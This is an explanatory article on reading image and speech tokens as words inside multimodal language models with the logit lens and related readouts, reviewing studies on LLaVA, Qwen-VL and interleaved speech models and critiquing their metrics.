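# Reading image and speech tokens as words inside multimodal language models: the logit lens and the tuned lens

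## What are image and speech tokens, and how does a lens turn them into words?

A multimodal language model accepts images or sound as well as text. Developers commonly build one by attaching a second network to a finished text model. The second network converts a picture or recording into a sequence of vectors, which the text model receives at positions where it would otherwise receive words. The text model is a transformer, which passes the words and these vectors through the same stack of layers. In each layer, the positions exchange information through a weighted mixing step called attention.

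Researchers can take a vector from the middle of this stack and find the word in the model's vocabulary that it matches best. The simplest tool for this is the logit lens. For a vector that came from a photograph of a cat, the best match is sometimes "cat". How informative the match is depends on details of construction and training.

### An image becomes 576 positions

Much of the work on images uses LLaVA-1.5, an open model that Liu, Li and colleagues presented in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023). It has an image encoder, a language model (Vicuna, an open chat model) and a small network between the two. The encoder is CLIP-ViT-L, a vision transformer trained to give matching images and captions similar vectors. It cuts a 336-by-336-pixel image into a 24-by-24 grid of patches, each 14 by 14 pixels. *Imp* (2024), a paper on multimodal models small enough for phones,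 gives the total as 576 vectors, arranged in a single row.

These vectors already hold information about more than their own patch. Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024) explain in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* that attention inside the encoder runs in both directions. After CLIP's 24 layers, the vector for the top-left corner can therefore carry information about the bottom-right corner.

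The language model, Vicuna, cannot use CLIP's vectors directly, because they have a different number of dimensions and their directions do not match those of its input space. A small network called the connector maps them into that space. In the first LLaVA, described in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023), the connector was a single matrix W, with H = W · Z, where Z holds the encoder's outputs and H holds the vectors that enter the language model. LLaVA-1.5 has two such layers with a nonlinear function (GELU) between them, according to *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026), a paper on a modified version of the model.

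Software splits the user's question into text tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and looks up a stored vector for each one. The language model receives a single sequence, with the 576 vectors from the image followed by the text vectors. An image token is a position in this sequence whose vector came from an image patch. The name is a little misleading because an image token, unlike a text token, has no entry in the vocabulary, and its vector need not resemble that of any word. Neo and colleagues describe the connector's outputs as soft prompts, which are continuous inputs that don't yield meaningful words when decoded directly through the vocabulary.

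### Sound comes in two forms

Many speech models follow the LLaVA plan but use an audio encoder. In Ultravox, the text prompt contains a placeholder for the recording, which the software replaces with vectors computed from the audio (Fixie.ai, *Model Card for Ultravox*). The encoder comes from Whisper, a speech recogniser. Qwen2-Audio also uses a Whisper encoder, and its input is a spectrogram with 128 frequency channels and a new column every 10 milliseconds. A pooling layer then halves the length of the encoder's output, leaving one vector for roughly every 40 milliseconds of sound (Chu, Xu and colleagues, 2024, *Qwen2-Audio Technical Report*). Qwen3-Omni replaced Whisper with the Qwen Team's own encoder, AuT, and lowered the rate to one vector per 80 milliseconds (Qwen Team, 2025, *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report*). *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) gives a rate of one vector per 160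 milliseconds for the next model.

Connectors for speech vary more than those for images. *Transcribe, Translate, or Transliterate* (Ògúnrèmí, Manning and colleagues, 2025) compares three models. Qwen2-Audio and Phi-4-Multimodal use small feed-forward networks much like LLaVA's. SALMONN uses a Q-Former, in which a fixed set of learned query vectors gathers information from a short window of sound. This reduces 30 seconds of audio to 88 vectors. The number of vectors per second determines how many positions a spoken word occupies, and therefore how many chances there are to find it with a lens. The last column below is calculated by simple division.

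| Model | Speech encoder | Sound per position | Positions for a half-second word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | Whisper large-v3 | 40 ms | 12 to 13 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | custom | 80 ms | about 6 |
| Qwen3-Omni | AuT | 80 ms | about 6 |
| Qwen3.5-Omni | AuT | 160 ms | about 3 |
| SALMONN | Whisper large-v2 and BEATs | 340 ms | 1 to 2 |

A position covering 40 milliseconds of speech is shorter than most single speech sounds, while one covering 340 milliseconds contains three or four sounds, sometimes a whole short word.

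The other design turns speech into a string of discrete units, much like text. An encoder such as HuBERT, trained on audio without transcripts, again produces a vector for each short stretch of sound. A quantiser then replaces each vector with the number of the nearest entry in a fixed codebook, which discards any detail the number doesn't capture. A recording might become unit 14, unit 62, unit 9. Each unit has its own vocabulary entry and stored vector, as a word does, so these models need no connector.

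*Interleaved Speech Language Models Latently Work In Text* (Sternberg, Maimon and Adi, 2026) studies models of this second design whose training data switch between text and speech units mid-sentence. In the paper's example, "the monkey climbed" appears as text, the next stretch as speech units, and "tree" as text again. To build such sequences, developers need time-stamped transcripts that show which units belong to which word.

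The choice between the two designs tends to depend on what a model has to produce. *On The Landscape of Spoken Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that text models with a speech input mostly take continuous vectors, while models that also generate speech mostly take discrete units. Another survey, *WavChat* (2024), finds no consensus on which is better. It reports that continuous input needs a connector and an extra training phase to align it, while discrete units leave that work to the language model. Some systems mix the two. In Qwen3-Omni, one component, the Thinker, takes in continuous vectors and writes text, and a separate one, the Talker, predicts codes for the voice. Audex, the model in *Unified Audio Intelligence Without Regressing on Text Intelligence* (2026), also takes in continuous vectors, but its developers added 65,536 speech codes to the text vocabulary so that a single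 model predicts both words and sounds.

A lens can return only what is in the model's vocabulary. LLaVA's vocabulary contains only text, so the lens returns text whatever the vector holds. In an interleaved speech model, the lens can also return a speech unit, so finding text at a speech position is informative.

### Hidden states and the unembedding matrix

Once the sequence is inside the language model, every position carries a vector that the layers revise. The vector at position i after layer l is a hidden state, written h(i, l). Neo and colleagues give the update rule:

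h(i, l) = h(i, l−1) + a(i, l) + f(i, l)

Here a is the output of the attention step, which brings in information from other positions, and f is the output of a feed-forward step, which works on one position at a time. Each layer adds these outputs to a running sum called the residual stream. LLaVA-1.5 with the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna has 32 layers, so each position has 33 hidden states, counting the input. A single image takes up 576 positions and so produces 576 × 33 = 19,008 hidden states.

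To predict the next token, the model normalises the hidden state from its last layer, which brings the vector to a standard scale, and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, W_U. This matrix has one vector for each item in the vocabulary, so the multiplication gives each item a score, called its logit. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results.

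### The logit lens

The logit lens applies this last step too early. It takes a hidden state from some intermediate layer and treats it as if it were the final one:

p = softmax(W_U · norm(h))

Both norm and W_U are taken unchanged from the model, so the method needs no training. Neo et al. and Sternberg et al. both trace it to a 2020 post by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist on the GPT family of text models. The method should work on text because the model is trained to predict the next token and all its layers write into one residual stream, where the prediction builds up gradually. A reading from an intermediate layer then looks like an early draft of the output.

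A model with two dimensions and three words shows the arithmetic. Let the unembedding vectors be (1, 0) for "cat", (0, 1) for "dog" and (0.5, 0.5) for "the", and let a hidden state after normalisation be h = (2, 1). Each score is an inner product:

- cat: 2 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 2
- dog: 2 × 0 + 1 × 1 = 1
- the: 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5 = 1.5

The exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 4.48, which add up to 14.59. Dividing each by this total gives probabilities of about 0.51 for "cat", 0.19 for "dog" and 0.31 for "the", so the lens outputs "cat".

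That result depends on using the inner product as the score. The inner product grows with the length of the word's vector, so if "the" had the vector (1, 1), its score would be 3 and it would rank first. Cosine similarity compares only directions, and it ranks "the" first for the same hidden state even with the original word vectors, at 0.95 against 0.89 for "cat". The softmax also cannot return "none of these", so even a vector of pure noise gets a top word, sometimes with a fairly high probability.

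*LATENTLENS* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) describes all these readouts with one scheme. Each readout scores the hidden state against a set of labelled reference vectors and returns the labels with the highest scores. The logit lens uses the unembedding vectors and the inner product, while an older readout uses the model's input word vectors and cosine similarity. Ògúnrèmí and colleagues apply a version of the older readout to the output of speech connectors. They first subtract the average of all word vectors so that a direction shared by the whole vocabulary does not inflate every match. The tuned lens keeps the unembedding matrix but first applies a learned affine correction to the hidden state, with a separate correction for each layer. LatentLens instead uses stored hidden states of words in real sentences as its reference vectors.

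### What training asks of an image or speech position

The explanation of why the lens works on text depends on next-token training, which LLaVA doesn't have at its image positions. Its developers present an image, a question and an answer, but compute the error only on the answer, so the training data never specifies which token should follow, say, patch 200. They first adjust only the connector (on 558,000 image-caption samples for LLaVA-1.5), then adjust the connector and the language model together (on 665,000 samples).

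Training corrections reach the image positions indirectly. The answer tokens draw on the image through attention, so an error in the answer changes how the model learns to process the image. But these corrections don't reach the last layer's output at an image position, because attention in that layer uses the states that enter it, and no later layer uses its output. Training therefore doesn't directly require this output to line up with the unembedding matrix, as it does at a text position. Neo and colleagues call it surprising that the lens works on such models at all.

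For their main experiments, Krojer and colleagues freeze the language model and train only the connector, so any words a lens finds there come from a language model whose weights were never trained on images. The speech models with continuous input have training targets similar to LLaVA's. Qwen2-Audio, for example, learns to predict the next text token from the audio and the text so far. Chu and colleagues count its language model's parameters as trainable, but Ògúnrèmí and colleagues list the language model as frozen. Ultravox has a frozen language model and an unusual target. Its developers train the connector and the Whisper encoder until the output scores match those of the text-only model, presumably when that model receives the same content in writing.

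Interleaved speech models are different. Sternberg and colleagues train theirs on next-token prediction throughout, so each speech position has its own target, usually the next speech unit, and the final hidden state there has to predict a sound. The models are not trained to transcribe speech, and the time-stamped transcripts are used only to build the mixed sequences. In the monkey example, a marker sits at each switch between speech and text. The target at the last speech unit before a switch is therefore the marker, and the model predicts the next word from the marker's position, so no speech position has a word as its target. However, the marker's position draws on the earlier speech states through attention, so training can shape those states to help predict the next written word, which is not the one the speaker has just said.

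### The order of the input

These language models use a causal mask, so each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. If the image comes before the question, the hidden states at the image positions are the same whether the user asks "What colour is the car?" or "Is there a dog?". A reading of "dog" at an image patch therefore cannot come from the user's wording, and the readings from one pass over the image hold for any question that follows.

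This follows from how the prompt is arranged, which can vary. Neo and colleagues place the image first. The original LLaVA was trained with a random order, so the first question came before the image in about half the samples, and in those the image states could depend on the question. Ultravox puts its audio wherever the placeholder is, typically after a written system prompt, so instructions in that prompt can influence the states at the audio positions.

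The mask also applies only to the language model, and CLIP has none. AuT uses attention windows of between one and eight seconds, so a vector that nominally covers 80 milliseconds may contain information about sound from well outside that span. If a word can be read at an audio position before the speaker has finished saying it, the language model may have anticipated the word, or the encoder may have already processed the rest of it.

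### A reading at the last text position is a different thing

Researchers have mostly used the logit lens on text, especially at the last position of a prompt, where the model produces its answer. A reading at that position is a prediction of the model's next token, so it can be checked against the token the model then emits. Comparing the two at each layer shows when the eventual answer becomes the top-ranked token.

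LLaVA produces no output at image positions, so only the researcher applies the unembedding matrix there. The resulting word has to be checked against something external, such as a label for the object shown in the patch. A match shows that the word is decodable, meaning that the stated readout can recover it from the hidden state. Testing whether later positions use the word requires a different experiment. The same applies to positions with continuous audio. At a speech-unit position, the model does produce an output, but it is a unit of sound, so if a word appears in the middle layers, that unit must replace it before the top layer.

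### How researchers count a hit

The strictest measure in common use is the top-1 match, which checks whether the highest-scoring token is the correct one. Neo and colleagues apply it to photographs with labelled objects and report the share of patches on an object whose top token is the object's name. This test rejects many sensible readings. For example, a patch on someone's jumper that decodes as the first piece of "sweater" counts as wrong if the object is labelled "person". However, Neo and colleagues use the best-scoring layer for each image, which raises the reported figure.

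The rank of the correct word is a less strict measure than a top-1 match. In the toy model, if the patch had shown a dog, the top-1 match would fail and the correct word would have rank 3. Recall@k is the share of cases in which the correct word is among the k highest-ranked candidates, so "dog" would be a miss at k = 2 and a hit at k = 3. The toy vocabulary has only three words, so any word would be a hit at k = 3. Qwen3-Omni's text vocabulary has 151,643 regular tokens, so the correct word is very unlikely to rank in the top ten by chance in any single reading.

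Researchers often check many positions and layers for each word, though. Sternberg and colleagues count a spoken word as recovered if it enters the top k at any of its speech positions, in any layer up to the one being tested, because the signal is sparse and appears in different places for different words. In a model with 28 layers, a word that spans ten positions therefore has 280 chances to be counted by the last layer. As a control, they run the same test on 20 other words of similar frequency for each correct word. The gap between the curves for correct and control words is a better guide to recovery than the height of either curve. They also ignore capitals and punctuation, and score only the first token of a word.

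Exact matching doesn't work when no single word is right, as with a patch of sky above a harbour, so Krojer and colleagues use GPT-5 as a judge. It receives the lens's top five words and the image, with a red box around the patch and its eight neighbours. It can accept a word as concrete (visible in the box), abstract (related in concept) or global (present elsewhere in the image), and a patch counts as interpretable if at least one of the five words is accepted. On 1,020 cases, the judge agreed with human annotators at a Cohen's kappa of 0.68, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. That is respectable for such a vague task, but the rule is generous. The same hidden states would score far lower if the top word had to match a fixed label, so percentages from the two kinds of study are not directly comparable.

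## Do image tokens decode as words for what the patch shows?

Early evidence suggested that image tokens would not decode as words for what the patch shows. *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space* (Merullo, Castricato and colleagues, 2022) connected an image encoder to a language model, froze both, and trained only a linear map between them. Neo and colleagues, citing this paper among others, argue that such a connector does not turn a picture of a car into something close to the stored vector for "car", even though the frozen language model already handles that vector correctly. They reason that the connector's outputs are soft prompts. These outputs also typically have much larger norms than word vectors.

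That result leaves open whether the later layers turn the connector's vectors into anything like words. The connector only has to supply vectors from which the language model can produce the right answer. Some early evidence suggested that the later layers do form words. According to *Phase Diagram of Vision Large Language Models Inference* (Wei, Shi and Inoue, 2024), Schwettmann and colleagues reported in 2023 that neurons in the feed-forward steps translate image content into related text, but the connector's outputs do not. *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics* (Feucht, Krojer and colleagues, 2026) lists a 2024 paper by Shukor and Cord among several that reported a gap between image and text representations in the early layers. If both findings are right, we should look for words in the middle and late layers.

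### About one object patch in four

Neo and colleagues applied the logit lens there. To measure the top-1 match in LLaVA-1.5, they used 170 photographs from COCO, a collection in which annotators have outlined and named the objects. They chose objects of 20,000 to 30,000 square pixels, which they describe as roughly half the picture's width and a third of its height.

At the best layer for each image (on average, layer 25.7 of 33), an average of 23.7% of the object's patches decoded to the correct class word. An object half as wide and a third as high as the picture covers 12 × 8 = 96 of LLaVA's 576 patches, so at that rate about 23 of them would decode to the object's name and the other 73 to something else. Chance can't explain this rate, since the name has to rank first among about 32,000 vocabulary entries.

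Choosing the best layer separately for each image can raise such a figure considerably. Suppose one photograph scores 30% at layer 24 and 10% at layer 28, and another scores the reverse. Picking the best layer for each gives an average of 30%, although no single layer averages more than 20%. A user reading a new, unlabelled photograph would have to fix the layer in advance, and should expect a score below 23.7%.

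Exact matching, by contrast, can undercount image tokens that decode as relevant words. The lens returns one token, and many class names are longer. Feucht and colleagues found that only 56 of COCO's 80 class names are single tokens in the vocabulary of Qwen3-VL, a family of open models from Alibaba, and only 51 are in that of LLaVA-NeXT-34B, a larger relative of LLaVA-1.5. Exact matching also rejects some words that are related to the object but aren't its name. Krojer and colleagues describe an image position where LatentLens returns "couch" and the logit lens returns "potato", apparently because "potato" is a plausible next word after "couch".

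The individual readings Neo and colleagues publish are often more specific than the label. Patches on a patterned sweater decode to the first piece of "sweater", but also to "diam" and "cross", which fit the knitted pattern. In a picture of a child in a go-kart, patches on the face decode to "look" and "gaz" (presumably "gaze"). In a picture of a switch, the intermediate layers give the words for "year" and "month" in Chinese and Korean. Neo and colleagues find this somewhat surprising, because earlier work on Llama models had found English tokens in the intermediate layers even when the models processed other languages.

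These examples are weaker evidence than the count because the researchers selected them, drew them from a range of middle and late layers, and completed the word fragments by what they call an educated guess. "Diam" could also begin "diameter", but the sweater in the photograph makes "diamond" the better reading.

One example also shows that a word at a patch need not describe that patch. In a picture of several apples, numbers that may refer to the count of apples appear at background positions. The numbers still appeared when Neo and colleagues replaced the input vectors at those positions with an average vector, so the language model must have produced them from something other than those patches. Neo and colleagues suggest the numbers may be an artefact of the model's processing.

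The main result, 23.7%, covers only patches on the object, so it would be the same even if "dog" also appeared all over the lawn behind the dog. Neo and colleagues' ablation experiments suggest that information about an object sits mostly at its own positions, but that is evidence about the input vectors, not about where the decoded words appear. Jiang and colleagues independently supported the basic observation with similar logit-lens findings at the same time, in work aimed at reducing hallucinations.

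### Reading a whole picture

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reading Images Like Texts*, applied the lens to entire images and printed the results as a "token map", a grid in which each cell holds the top token for one patch. Their map for a photograph of a bear on a log, made with LLaVA-1.5-7B, has "bear" in about forty of its 576 cells, clustered where the animal is. "Ears", "face" and "fur" appear within the cluster or at its edge. "Rock" and "wall" fill much of the background, and "logs" and "water" appear below.

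The same map contains a lot of noise. The token "in" appears throughout, along with punctuation and blanks, and Li and colleagues treat such tokens as meaningless. "Polar" appears in many cells far from the bear, where it may reflect an association with the scene but does not describe the wall. A few cells hold fragments of German and Polish words with no visible connection to the picture.

To decide which layer to print, Li and colleagues measured what they call the emergence of representative words. They took 500 images from GQA, a set of photographs whose annotations name the main objects. For each layer of the language model they counted the image positions whose top token was one of those names, and divided by the number of image positions:

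emergence rate = n* / N_V

Here n* is the number of positions with a matching token and N_V is the total, 576 for LLaVA-1.5. The measure differs from Neo and colleagues' in two ways. Its denominator includes the background, so a picture with one small object can't score highly however well the lens works. It also counts the name of any annotated object as a match at any position, so "bear" on the log would count. It works well for comparing layers within a model, as Li and colleagues did, but less well for comparing models. For LLaVA-1.5-7B they selected layer 25 of 32, very close to Neo and colleagues' average, although the two studies used different images and rules.

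Li and colleagues also checked the maps against a benchmark called POPE, which asks whether a named object is in a picture. They ignored the model's answer and recorded "yes" if the object's name or a synonym appeared anywhere in the map. The accuracy, precision and recall were almost identical to those of LLaVA-1.5 when it answers the questions normally. Precision would have been lower if the maps often contained the names of absent objects, so the words on them are not just a list of things that tend to be in photographs. The similar scores are not enough to support their conclusion that the map faithfully represents how the model recognises objects, since two methods can have the same error rate and make their errors on different pictures.

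*Reading Images Like Texts* also claims that recognition happens in two stages in the image encoder, not the language model, with attributes first and objects afterwards. Li and colleagues cut the encoder off after a chosen layer, sent the unfinished vectors through the connector and the language model, and read the result at the language model's layer 25. On 50 images, attribute words such as "fur" and "yellow" became more common from encoder layer 5, peaked at around layer 15, and then gave way to object names such as "bear". The language model was the same throughout and served only to put the encoder's state into words.

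LLaVA's developers trained the connector on vectors from the end of the encoder, so it may handle earlier ones badly, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. They argue that each encoder layer adds to a running sum, so the connector has in effect seen the earlier layers' contributions too. Training a separate connector for each layer would be a cleaner test, but they leave that to future work because of the cost.

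### How many of the caption's words appear?

Wei and colleagues compared the decoded words with captions for 400 images from COCO and 400 from Winoground, a small hand-made set of image and caption pairs. At each layer, they measured recall, the fraction of caption words that the lens returned. Recall rose from 0.1 to 0.39 across the middle layers, 10 to 32, and fell from about layer 33 onward.

The paper covers two models, LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, but does not state which model or size the curve shows. LLaVA-1.5-7B has only 32 layers, so a curve that continues past layer 33 probably comes from a model built on the 13-billion-parameter Vicuna, which has 40. If so, the peak is at about 80% of the model's depth, consistent with the two LLaVA studies above.

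A recall of 0.39 means that the lens finds a fair share of the caption's words somewhere in the image, but it doesn't measure whether each word appears at the right patch. If the curve is from InstructBLIP, patch-level accuracy hardly applies, because that model uses a Q-Former, as SALMONN does for sound, and its outputs depend on the instruction and don't correspond to fixed squares of the image. Some of the recall could also come from small words such as "a", "on" and "in". Captions are full of them, Wei and colleagues describe no filter for them, and "in" appears throughout Li and colleagues' LLaVA maps.

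Wei and colleagues link the curve's fall in the last layers to a separate measurement, the average cosine similarity between the hidden states of image tokens and those of text tokens. This similarity rises in the first few layers, dips slightly between about layers 3 and 10, then climbs for most of the remaining depth before dropping near the end. They suggest that the language model encodes the image in the middle layers and then shifts towards preparing its output. The model never has to produce output at image positions, but it was trained on text, where the last layers must produce the next token, and it may process image positions the same way. A reading like "potato" for a couch would fit that explanation, though none of these measurements tests it.

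### Newer models

The LLaVA-1.5 figures are early results on a model from 2023. Neo and colleagues repeated their count on one other model, Qwen2-VL-2B, with 253 COCO images. Only 6.5% of the patches decoded to the correct class word at the best layer, on average layer 25.1 of 29. Unlike in LLaVA-1.5, some patches decoded correctly even in the early layers. Neo and colleagues suggest that Qwen2-VL-2B's connector gives a better initial match to the language model, but did not test this.

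The drop from 23.7% to 6.5% is hard to interpret because the second model is much smaller and has a different encoder, connector and training history. Language may also explain part of the drop. Li and colleagues found meaningful tokens in both English and Chinese in the maps of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the next generation of the same family. If Qwen2-VL behaves the same way, a patch that decodes to the Chinese word for "dog" would presumably count as a miss, and the true share of sensible readings would be higher than 6.5% by an unknown amount.

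Feucht and colleagues tested three recent models (Qwen3-VL in two sizes and Molmo2-O-7B) and the older LLaVA-NeXT-34B. For each COCO class whose name is a single token, they compared 512 images that contain the object with 512 that don't, or 128 of each for the largest model. In each layer, they took the highest probability that the class word reached at any image position. By this measure, the plain logit lens began to distinguish the two groups only in the late layers, and its readings in earlier layers were mostly noise.

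For the two Qwen3-VL models, they also measured where in the picture the word appears, which the 23.7% figure does not show. They gave each position the highest probability that the class word reached there in any layer, marked the positions above a threshold, and compared the marked area with the outline of the object. The usual score for this is intersection over union, which is the number of positions that are both marked and on the object divided by the number that are either. The logit lens scored 0.161 on Qwen3-VL-8B and 0.223 on Qwen3-VL-2B. About 15.7% of the positions in the test lie on the object, so marking every position would score roughly 0.157, almost the same as the logit lens on the 8B model.

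The logit lens does better on average precision, which measures how well the positions are ranked and doesn't depend on one threshold. It scored 0.374 on the 8B model and 0.462 on the 2B model, compared with about 0.16 for a random order. The class word tends to be more probable on the object than off it, but the boundary is very blurred. Feucht and colleagues think part of the blur may come from register tokens, positions the encoder uses to store general information about the image regardless of what is at that spot.

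Feucht and colleagues chose the thresholds that gave the best overlap on a separate set of 128 images. For the logit lens on Qwen3-VL-8B, the best threshold was a probability of 0.0003. The class word therefore seems to have a very low probability at many of the patches it belongs to, even at the most favourable layer for each position. Counting top tokens, as Neo and colleagues did, would probably miss the word at most of these patches.

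### Patches that contain printed words

Photographs are hard to test partly because no single word is the right output for a patch of sweater. Printed text avoids this problem. In *VLMs Read Aloud*, Shi (2026) rendered passages of text as images and applied the logit lens to four sizes of Qwen3-VL. Shi tested whether a word drawn in a patch appeared among the top five tokens at that position, using words drawn elsewhere in the same image as a control.

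In Qwen3-VL-8B, which has 36 layers, the drawn words entered the top five only from layer 24 on. The rate reached half its maximum at layer 30 and peaked at layers 32 to 34. Control words entered the top five about 2% of the time. The peak rate was 15% for characters about 6 pixels tall, 27% when Shi enlarged the image two and a half times, and 20% at five times. Enlarging the image did not change the layer at which words became readable.

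The readings are real and specific to the patch, since a word from elsewhere on the page matches far less often. But 27% is low for a test with a known answer and five attempts. Long words may account for some of the misses, because one position can hold only part of a word and the vocabulary may split the word in a different place. The rate is low even though these images have no ambiguous labels, so ambiguous labels can't be the only reason that counts on photographs are low.

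None of these later studies repeats the count of top tokens on object patches, so Qwen2-VL-2B's 6.5% is still the only figure directly comparable with LLaVA-1.5's 23.7%. The lens gives a weaker and less accurately located signal on Qwen3-VL-8B than on Qwen3-VL-2B, so the newer work doesn't suggest that better models are easier to read with it.

### How deep are the words?

Layer numbers are easier to compare than percentages if they are divided by the model's total number of layers, as in the last column below. The measures differ, and Shi's figures mark the point where the rate reaches half its maximum, so the maximum comes somewhat later.

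| Model | Source | What the lens had to return | Layer | Share of depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Neo and colleagues | name of the object | 25.7 of 33 | 78% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Li and colleagues | name of any main object | 25 of 32 | 78% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | Neo and colleagues | name of the object | 25.1 of 29 | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Li and colleagues | name of any main object | last | 100% |
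| Qwen3-VL-2B | Shi | word drawn in the patch | 23 of 28 | 82% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | Shi | word drawn in the patch | 27 of 36 | 75% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Shi | word drawn in the patch | 30 of 36 | 83% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | Shi | word drawn in the patch | 60 of 64 | 94% |

(For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Li and colleagues' text calls the chosen layer both the final one and number 32, while their own table of models gives its language model 28 layers.)

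Every figure falls in the last third of the model, and most lie between 75% and 90% of its depth. In LLaVA-1.5 the words are clearest some way before the last layer, whereas Li and colleagues chose the last layer for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The differences show no simple trend with model size. The 4B version of Qwen3-VL becomes readable at a smaller fraction of its depth than the 2B version, and the 32B version at a much larger fraction than either.

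Averages like these also hide differences between objects in the same model. *Encoded but Unused* (2026) sampled five image tokens inside each of three annotated objects and printed the top word at every layer. The tokens on a plate were uninformative in the early layers and gave "plate", "white" and "round" only from the middle layers onward. On a hat and a bowl, the object's name ranked first in the earliest layers, and "red" and "glass" appeared in later ones. Three illustrative objects are too few to show how common early emergence is, but they show that the tendency toward late emergence has exceptions.

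Some of the tendency comes from the logit lens itself, which applies a matrix trained for the last layer and so favours hidden states that resemble the last layer's. A word can be present in an earlier layer in a form that this matrix doesn't pick up. Feucht and colleagues used the weights of the model's own attention heads to build a different readout, which recovered sensible words for image patches at layer 0, before the language model had processed the image.

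## Do speech tokens decode as the words being spoken?

Words decoded from speech, like those decoded from printed text, can be checked, because a time-stamped transcript shows which word the speaker is saying at each position. Sternberg and colleagues used such transcripts to test interleaved speech models. They found that the spoken word often appears as a text token in the intermediate layers, even though the models were not trained to transcribe, and they call this implicit transcription. Results for models with continuous audio input are fewer and harder to compare.

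### From speech units to text and back

The main model in the study is SIMS-Llama-3.2-3B, a text model further trained on text, speech units and mixtures of the two. It has 28 layers and a vocabulary of 500 speech units and about 128,000 text tokens. The lens can return either kind.

Sternberg and colleagues first measured how much probability the lens gave to each kind of token, regardless of which word it returned. At every position of a spoken word, they added up the probabilities of all text tokens and, separately, of all speech units, then kept the highest total of each for the word. In layers 0 to 2, speech units have most of the probability. From layer 2 to layer 25 it moves to text, and in layers 26 to 28 it returns to speech units. When the input is written text, the probability stays on text tokens throughout.

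The training requires the return to speech units at the end, but it doesn't require the middle layers to favour text.

The measure may make the shift look more complete than it is. It takes the highest text score and the highest speech score separately, so a word with one position at 90% text and another at 90% speech units scores 0.9 on both. The text vocabulary is also about 250 times larger than the speech vocabulary, so if a hidden state held no information and the lens spread its probability evenly, more than 99% of it would fall on text.

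To deal with the difference in size, Sternberg and colleagues repeated the measurement with only the top 200 tokens and saw the same pattern. This removes the long tail of tiny probabilities, but if the 200 tokens come from the joint vocabulary, a random ranking would still contain less than one speech unit on average. The shift is therefore suggestive at best until we know whether the text tokens are the right words, which they tested next.

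### Finding the spoken word

Sternberg and colleagues wrote 282 short prompts with the last word missing, such as "The capital of France is", "the opposite of hot is" and "one plus one equals". They used a speech synthesiser, Kokoro-82M, to read the prompts aloud, and used time stamps from Whisper large-v3 to match speech tokens to words. They then applied the logit lens at each word's positions to look for the word itself and the word after it, and at the last spoken word's positions to look for the answer, which is not in the recording.

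| Target | In the top 1 | Top 5 | Top 10 | Top 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word being spoken | 37.2% | 55.2% | 61.9% | 73.8% |
| Next word | 10.3% | 19.2% | 23.9% | 45.8% |
| Unspoken answer | 23.2% | 34.4% | 41.6% | 56.8% |

The control words score far lower in the published curves. The training mixture matters a great deal. Sternberg and colleagues also trained a model of the same size from scratch without interleaved data, which provides another baseline. In that model, the spoken word never ranks first and is in the top ten for only 5.8% of words, but it is in the top 30 for 25.3%, so the figures in the last column are much less impressive than they look.

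The next word is harder to find than the current one, partly because a prompt can continue in several ways. After "United", both "Kingdom" and "States" are reasonable, but only the word in the prompt counts as a hit. The answers are less ambiguous, which may be why they score higher than next words.

The answer figures have a different weakness, because the control words match the answer in frequency but not in meaning. They can't show whether the lens returns the right day or just days of the week. A top ten has room for all seven days or all ten digits, and many of the prompts are sums. The top-1 figure of 23.2% is better evidence that a particular answer is decodable. The published answer percentages are all multiples of 0.8, which suggests that they cover 125 prompts rather than the full 282. With 125 prompts, the margin of error on 41.6% is about nine percentage points either way.

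The model may also retrieve facts differently from speech than from text, even when the answer appears in its hidden states. *Do Factual Recall Mechanisms Carry over from Text to Speech* (Modica, Landin and colleagues, 2026) found weaker and more diffuse causal traces of factual recall for spoken prompts than for written ones in SpiritLM, another interleaved model.

### Why 61.9% is a lenient figure

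A hit counts if it occurs at any of the word's speech tokens, in any layer. The median word covers six speech tokens, so it has 168 chances of a hit in a 28-layer model.

Sternberg and colleagues repeated the count with stricter rules about position. Recall in the top ten fell from about 62% to 33.9% when they used only the last position of each word, and to 9.2% when they used only the first. On average, the lens found the word at 22.9% of the word's positions. All these figures count a hit in any layer. The drop was proportionally larger in a model built on Qwen2.5-3B, from 32.9% with any position to 9.2% with only the last.

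When the lens finds a word in a layer, the word appears at only one or two positions in 82% of cases. Many readings also disappear after a few layers. Of the words that the lens finds at least once, 38% stay in the top ten for five or more consecutive layers after they first appear, and 17% stay for ten or more. These percentages may be too low, because a word that appears briefly, disappears and then returns for longer is counted as brief.

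The 61.9% figure supports the claim that a spoken word can usually be decoded somewhere in the hidden states that belong to it. Someone using the lens to transcribe an unknown recording would get far fewer words right, because they would have to choose one position, one layer and one candidate without knowing the word.

Context could account for some of the hits. The prompts are formulaic, and thirty of them ask for capital cities. After processing "the capital", the model can predict "of" before it has used any of that word's sound. If "of" then appears in the top ten at the next few positions, it could be left over from that prediction rather than transcribed from the speech. The low scores for next words suggest that prediction can't explain most hits, but the published figures don't separate function words from words like "capital".

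### A prompt from sound to "London"

Sternberg and colleagues give the model "The capital of the United Kingdom is" as speech units, with no text, and apply the lens at every position and layer. They plot the readings on a grid, with time along one axis and depth along the other, which shows how the readings develop.

While the speaker is saying "Kingdom", the lens first returns "king" and later "kingdom". By the end of the prompt, it also returns "London", which nobody has said. The model outputs none of these words as text, because speech units again dominate the predictions in the top layers.

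Across the prompts, Sternberg and colleagues did not consistently find the model transcribing each word before predicting the next one, so the two kinds of reading may overlap. The grid labels each position with the most probable "relevant" text token and doesn't show how many irrelevant tokens ranked higher.

Sternberg and colleagues also recorded single words, without the context of a surrounding sentence. The lens returns "why" before "white", and "lie" at the start of "lime". For "teacher", it passes through "tea" and "teach". For "Pakistan", it first returns "pack" and then pieces such as "istan".

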